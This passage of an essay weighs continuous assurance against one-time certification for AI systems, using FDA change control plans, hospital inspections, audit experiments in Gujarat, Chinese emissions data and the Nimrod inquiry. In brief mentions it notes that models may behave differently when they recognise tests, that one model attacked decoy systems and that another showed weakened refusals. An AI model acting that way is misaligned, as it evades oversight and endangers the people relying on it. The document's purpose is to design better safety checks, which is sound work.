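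On 7 November 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a change control plan for Fibresolve. The plan allows Imvaria to change the model's architecture, train it on new data, and add inputs such as age, sex and lung-function results. For each type of change, Imvaria has to compare the new version with the previous one and apply the statistical standards from the original authorisation.

The following July, Imvaria reported in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) that its second version combines the old model with a new one that also uses age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these are missing, the software falls back on the whole first version. This is safer than the shop's decision to restore its old filter but keep its new model, because Imvaria had tested the fallback as a complete system.

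They tested both versions on the same 300 patients as before, 83 of whom had the disease:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it flagged | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other patients whom it left unflagged | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The versions disagreed on only ten patients. Version 2 was right about six more patients overall, so it must have been right in eight of those ten cases and wrong in two. The result is encouraging, but chance could easily explain it.

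However, the plan only required evidence that version 2's sensitivity and specificity were no more than ten percentage points below version 1's, and version 2 met this requirement comfortably. The margin is generous, because if sensitivity fell by ten points, from 41% to 31%, the software would miss about a quarter of the patients whom version 1 catches. The plan also keeps the original minimum standards, but the minimum for sensitivity is only 30%.

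Using the same patients twice makes the comparison more precise, because any difference must come from the software. But the FDA's doubts about the old scans then apply to version 2 as well. The more often a company tests on the same patients, the more it learns about which designs do well on them. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues kept these patients out of the training data but acknowledge that their study is not a new independent validation.

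Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that the plan was part of the original authorisation, but the FDA's 2025 summary describes it as an addition to the original device. They also write that the plan set the ten-point margin in advance. The FDA's public summary includes a promise of at least "non-inferior" performance but no figure, so outsiders can't confirm when Imvaria chose the margin. Publishing the pass marks along with the plan would let them check.

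### Repeated updates and "bio-creep"

Drug researchers call the gradual decline that can occur when each version is compared only with the last "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether automatic approval of AI updates would cause the same problem. They simulated two simple policies, one that compared each update with the version in use and another that compared it with the original device. Bio-creep regularly occurred under these policies.

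Even if a company compares every update with the original, an update can still be worse than the version it replaces if that version had improved on the original. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad update will be approved. If each bad update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that submits a different one every month has a 46% chance of getting at least one approved within a year.

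Feng and colleagues also designed policies that limit the expected number of bad approvals. These policies give the company an error budget, which each test partly uses up, and compare an update with several earlier versions. In the simulations, they controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the good updates that the simple policies would have approved.

These guarantees assume that the patient population doesn't change, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that they can fail when it does. The guarantees would be even less reliable for a fraud filter, since fraudsters change their behavior on purpose.

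### How many devices have plans

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had a change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The share may have risen since, because the final guidance came out only in December 2024. But the plans are new, and the total number of AI devices had already passed 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

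There is much less evidence about how well companies monitor their devices after approval, which these counts don't measure. The FDA's guidance on plans says it expects companies to track safety and performance as they make changes, and suggests they decide in advance when to return to an earlier version. Separate draft guidance from 2025 covers monitoring for data drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. Neither document is binding, but the FDA can impose specific duties on a device's maker, as it did when it required a study of modern scans for Fibresolve.

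Outsiders often lack the information to check for themselves. Only 77 of the 168 public summaries from 2024 reported the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients in the data. Hospital staff may therefore be unable to tell from a summary whether their own patients differ from those in the tests.

### Which AI changes a company can plan in advance

A change control plan works if the company can state the change, the intended use and a meaningful test beforehand. The shop has no regulator for its refund assistant, but its finance director could approve a plan in the same way. Some changes would suit such a plan better than others:

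| Change | Can the shop approve it in advance? |
|---|---|
| Retrain the filter every week on new fraud | Yes, with set pass marks and fresh test cases |
| Replace the model inside the filter | Yes, because the filter still only scores messages |
| Extend the filter to Polish | Yes, with a separate test in Polish |
| Adjust the approval threshold within a set range | Yes, if the shop has tested the highest value |
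| Fine-tune the assistant to sound warmer | Partly, because refusals may weaken in ways that the tests don't cover |
| Replace the assistant's base model | Only for risks that the shop already knows how to test |
| Let the assistant change delivery addresses | No, because this is a new use with new risks |

For the weekly retraining, the description would allow new training data but no change to the assistant's model, prompt or permissions. The protocol might require the new filter to block at least 880 of 1,000 fraudulent requests and at most 2% of honest ones. If the model and the employee perform as they did in March, about seven fraudulent payments would go through with a filter that blocks 880, within the limit of ten. If the new filter fails this test, the old one stays in use. The impact assessment would consider whether a stricter filter blocks too many customers who write in Polish.

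The shop could keep the test cases current by replacing some of them every month. To keep the comparison fair, it could run the original, current and proposed filters on the new set. But a plan for routine retraining doesn't cover new kinds of attack, most of which got past Piet and colleagues' retrained detector.

A new base model is harder because the shop's assistant can write almost anything, and nobody has a complete list of what it should refuse. The size of the change alone does not explain the difficulty, since Fibresolve's plan allows a new architecture, and version 2 used one. That is manageable because Fibresolve can give only two answers, and doctors can eventually establish which patients had the disease.

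New abilities are the main problem. If a hospital monitor's model learns to predict instability, the company can leave that feature out of the product until the FDA has reviewed it. But users of a general-purpose chatbot can find its new abilities themselves, even if the developer doesn't advertise them. A plan could require that a new model refuse as many known harmful requests as the old one. That requirement would have caught the weakened refusals in the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, but it would not have caught GPT-5.6 Sol's attacks on decoy systems until someone had thought to build a test for them.

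The supplier of a general-purpose model also can't state one intended use, because thousands of customers use the model for different things. The supplier can plan changes to particular safeguards, such as a filter for biological misuse, but a new base model needs a new assessment. A customer with a narrow use can plan for more changes. If the shop's payment server capped refunds made without human approval at a total of $500 a day, the shop could lose no more than that each day to small frauds, whichever model it used. It could then accept a new model for refunds after a short test, though the cap wouldn't stop the model from revealing customers' addresses.

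The shop can follow such a plan only if it knows when the supplier changes the model. An identifier like the RXSWIN would help if customers could read it automatically and the supplier had to change it whenever old safety results might no longer apply. But a carmaker can usually separate the steering software from the music player, while every update to a model's weights could affect its refusals. The supplier should therefore change the identifier whenever it updates the weights, even if its own tests look good, as OpenAI's mostly did before the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

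## Whether more frequent checking makes systems safer: evidence from audits and inspections

A carmaker that retests after every update and a shop that plants test frauds every week both expect more checking to mean fewer failures. Researchers have tested that expectation in hospitals, factories and power plants, with mixed results. None of those studies involves AI, but they help separate factors that usually change together: how often someone checks, whether the people being inspected expect it, who pays the checker, and whether the measurements are accurate.

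### Hospitals during an inspection

Inspectors from The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, arrive without notice, so staff can't prepare for a particular date, but they know about the inspection as soon as it starts. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. It used 2008 to 2012 records from 1,984 hospitals for patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people.

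Of the 244,787 patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of about 1.46 million patients admitted in other weeks. Adjusting for differences between the patients narrowed the gap to 0.12 percentage points, or about 290 fewer deaths, though the true number could be anywhere from about 25 to 540. But when the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, the real drop was bigger than 99.5% of the drops they got by chance. The effect was largest in major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell from 6.41% to 5.93%.

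The improvement disappeared after the inspectors left. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, Barnett compared the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police officer. Jena suspected that staff were more focused during inspections, but the researchers couldn't tell which changes in behaviour had saved lives.

Continuous assurance might make the gain permanent by keeping staff under constant observation, but staff could also get used to being watched. The study compares weeks with and without inspectors, so it can't show whether monthly inspections would do better than yearly ones. At the shop, any effect of observation would depend on the control. The payment server rejects the same refunds whether or not anyone is watching, while the employee may read more carefully during an audit. A model that recognises tests may also change its behaviour.

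Mortality fell significantly during inspections, but infection rates and two standard measures of patient safety did not change significantly. A hospital that monitored only those measures would have missed the fall in mortality, and might also miss an equally large rise.

Monitoring hospital mortality has exposed at least one serious failure. Since 2007, an English system has applied cumulative-sum charts to routine hospital records and produced monthly mortality alerts for 122 diagnoses and procedures. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, alerts soon after it started were critical in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, which found severe failings in emergency care. An inspector who visited every few years might have found the same problems much later. This one success doesn't show how many bad hospitals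 the charts missed.

The evidence on accreditation as a whole is also mixed. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits and five found none. Some of the reported benefits may exist because well-run hospitals find it easier to meet the standards. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* followed hospitals over time and found no significant overall improvement, and deaths in hospital rose after accreditation. Accredited hospitals may have started to receive sicker patients, but the researchers weren't sure that this explained the rise.

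### Auditors who don't depend on the factory

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, although doing one properly at a typical textile factory cost about $800. Auditors could charge so little because many didn't take all the measurements.

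The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, they changed the audits in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
- Independent engineers came back unannounced to recheck 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
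- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed better with the rechecks earned more.

The remaining factories kept the old system, and near the end of the experiment the engineers rechecked some of those too. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, with 73% just below it (between 75% and 100% of the limit). The engineers found 59% over the limit and only 19% just below it. If factories had been staying just under the limit to save money, the rechecks would have shown the same cluster there.

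The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories also polluted less under the new system, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. Capping the few most extreme readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Better information probably helped only because the regulator was willing to act on it. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water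 or electricity of about one factory in ten.

Auditors made the same three visits a year under both systems, so more frequent checking can't explain the result, except possibly through the rechecks. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The accuracy bonus probably helped, since reported pollution jumped when it began. There is also tentative evidence that a recent recheck made auditors more accurate at factories under the old system.

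AI companies usually choose their own assessors too, and a central fund could pay those assessors instead. It might be easier to adopt rechecks, in which a second laboratory reruns some of an auditor's tests. If the laboratory reran a random 20% of the tests, an auditor who had invented ten results would have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of having none of them rechecked. The company would have to keep the version that the auditor tested and give the laboratory access to it.

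### Twice as many inspections

The same researchers ran another experiment in Gujarat at the same time, and this one did change how often the regulator inspected factories. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how they doubled the inspection rate for some factories and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. These factories complied only slightly more often than the others.

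The extra inspections probably had little effect because they went to the wrong places. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, half got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to pollute most might get ten. Random inspections found fewer extreme violators. In simulations based on a model of the regulator's choices, the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The researchers measured the weak effect of doubling inspections directly in the experiment, but the threefold estimate also depends on their model.

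Random assignment helped in the experiment that applied it to auditors, because factories could no longer choose a lenient one. It did not help in the other experiment, where it sent inspectors to factories that probably had no violations to hide.

The shop should therefore run most of its extra tests on risky changes, such as a new model or a higher approval threshold, but keep some random ones. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about how much each factory polluted, and a shop that tests only where it expects problems won't learn about problems elsewhere.

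### Hourly readings from Chinese power plants

By the end of 2013, China required more than 14,000 industrial firms to upload pollution readings to public websites every hour, which is close to what supporters of continuous monitoring want for AI. Existing coal power plants had to meet stricter sulphur dioxide limits from July 2014. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) used satellite data to check whether the reported improvement was real.

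Satellites measure the pollution over a whole area, so the comparison used only plants with at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 km. There were 35 of these. The results depended on how strict the new limit was:

| | Most regions | Most polluted and populous regions |
|---|---|---|
| Old limit (mg/m³) | 400 | 400 |
| New limit (mg/m³) | 200 | 50 |
| Change in the plants' own readings | −28% | −40% |
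| Change in satellite readings | −19% | No clear change |

(The paper gives these changes on a logarithmic scale, on which the 40% fall appears as 51%.)

If the satellite measurements had matched the plants' readings as closely in the strictest regions as elsewhere, they should have shown a fall of about 28%. The data are compatible with a fall of up to about 17%, so there may have been some improvement, but probably much less than the plants reported. This part of the comparison uses only 190 monthly observations.

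Karplus and colleagues think falsified data are a plausible explanation, but they don't claim to have proved it. Plants in the strictest regions sometimes reported no data for a few weeks, then returned with much better readings. Penalties for falsifying data had also been lower than penalties for breaking the limit. But plants could instead have shifted production to dirtier units that had no monitors. Falsification can't have been universal, because about half the hourly readings reported in the strictest regions soon after the deadline exceeded the new limit.

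Taking readings more often than hourly won't help if someone has tampered with the sensor or the dirtiest chimney doesn't have one. A second source of data that the plant doesn't control might. Similarly, the shop could compare its number of refunds with the warehouse's count of returned goods, which neither the assistant nor the support desk can edit. This wouldn't catch every fraud, since some customers get refunds without returning anything, but a growing gap between the two counts would be hard to explain away.

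### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case for Nimrod aircraft had been completed 18 months earlier. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. In a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books), the inquiry called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

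According to the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the people involved in the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Writing the safety case became a matter of filling in forms. Haddon-Cave (2017) adds in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the Royal Air Force's engineers and crews at the aircraft's home base had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. About 40% of the listed risks were never properly resolved, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

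Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases were left on the shelf once they were finished, which is an argument for keeping them up to date. But the Nimrod's safety case was wrong from the start, and he also found that auditors tended to check the process of writing safety cases and not their substance. Monthly audits of that kind would have kept finding the Nimrod's paperwork in order. The safety case needed a reviewer who knew the aircraft and would ask what happened if fuel reached the hot pipes.

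One disaster can't show how often safety cases fail. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* argues that a critique by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson gives the Nimrod disaster too much space, and that published North Sea data don't support one of her criticisms of offshore oil and gas safety cases. Haddon-Cave himself calls safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of assuming safety.

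### Direct evidence on AI systems

No published experiment seems to have assigned some AI systems to yearly checks and others to continuous ones, then compared the harm. The nearest evidence is the jailbreak study by Piet and colleagues, in which weekly retraining prevented nearly all of a detector's decline. But that gain came from updating the detector, and measuring it every week without retraining would not have stopped the decline. SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra led to a repair before release, but this is a single case, and it shows the value of checking at the right moment more than of checking often.

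Some findings from other fields should apply to AI quite well. People who assess AI companies face the same temptation as Gujarat's auditors if their next contract depends on a good report. An AI company also controls its own logs, much as a power plant controls its monitors.

The finding that extra inspections have a weak effect is harder to apply to AI systems. A factory keeps much the same boilers and chimneys from one month to the next, so a second visit may find only what the first one found. A repeated test is more likely to find something new in an AI system that changes 50 times a year. Repeating an automated test also takes less work than sending an inspector back to a factory.

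A large AI supplier could measure how much the frequency of checking matters by running planted tests weekly for a random half of its customers and quarterly for the rest. It could then count how many days broken controls stayed in use in each group. For a fair comparison, it would need to date each failure using something other than the tests, such as change logs.

### Objections to continuous assurance

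Constant measurement can lead people to improve the score instead of the system. An engineer who sees a fraud filter's results every morning may adjust it until it catches every planted fraud without getting better at catching real ones. People can cheat on a single test too, as Volkswagen did, but a daily score gives them more chances to practise. The best defence is to keep some test cases secret, replace them regularly and have someone else recheck a random sample, though this doesn't remove the problem. Under Gujarat's new audit system, auditors still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while the rechecks put only 14% there.

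People can also learn to ignore frequent warnings. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and because no disaster followed, the leaks stopped looking dangerous. Haddon-Cave calls this "normalization of deviance". A system that raises a small alarm every day could have the same effect, and even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when real harm is rare. Staff at the English mortality system assess each alert before sending it to a hospital, which takes time but means that hospitals get fewer unnecessary letters. The shop could do the same. It could also require someone to either fix the cause of any recurring alarm or sign a note explaining why the cause is acceptable. The note wouldn't remove the risk, but it would make the risk harder to forget.

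The most serious objection to continuous assurance is false reassurance. An old certificate carries a date that might make a buyer suspicious, but a live status page looks current even if it measures the wrong thing. The Chinese plants' hourly data probably looked more trustworthy than an occasional inspection, and in the strictest regions the data may have been badly wrong. To address this, continuous assurance needs outside evidence to check its measurements against, and the status page should list what nobody has tested. If a company can provide neither, a dated test result may mislead people less than a live status page.

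Small developers may not be able to afford audits. Under the old system in Gujarat, audits were compulsory but the going price didn't cover the work, so factories bought paperwork instead of real testing. The same could happen if every small AI company had to buy a cheap audit. That is another reason to reserve compulsory audits for the larger risks, and to pay enough for real testing. Under Gujarat's new system, a central fund paid for the audits of small and medium-sized factories. But the researchers had raised that money for the study, so the experiment doesn't show who should pay in the long run. An AI fund could charge each developer according to its revenue, although large companies would presumably object to paying for their competitors' audits.

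The last objection is that retesting delays urgent repairs. Suppose the shop's assistant starts showing customers' addresses to strangers, 30 times an hour. If the repaired version has to pass a six-hour test first, another 180 addresses leak. The shop can avoid most of this by turning off the order lookup at once and testing the repair afterwards. Some faults come from the model itself and can't be switched off this way. For those, the shop could release the repair after a short test, finish the full test within a day, and keep the previous version ready in case the repair makes things worse.

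One-time certification doesn't avoid this delay. If a certificate covers a single configuration, an urgent repair either takes the system outside the certificate or has to wait for the certifier. Continuous assurance can include an emergency route from the beginning, but engineers in a hurry may come to call every change an emergency. The shop's auditors should count how often people use the route and check that the full tests were done afterwards.
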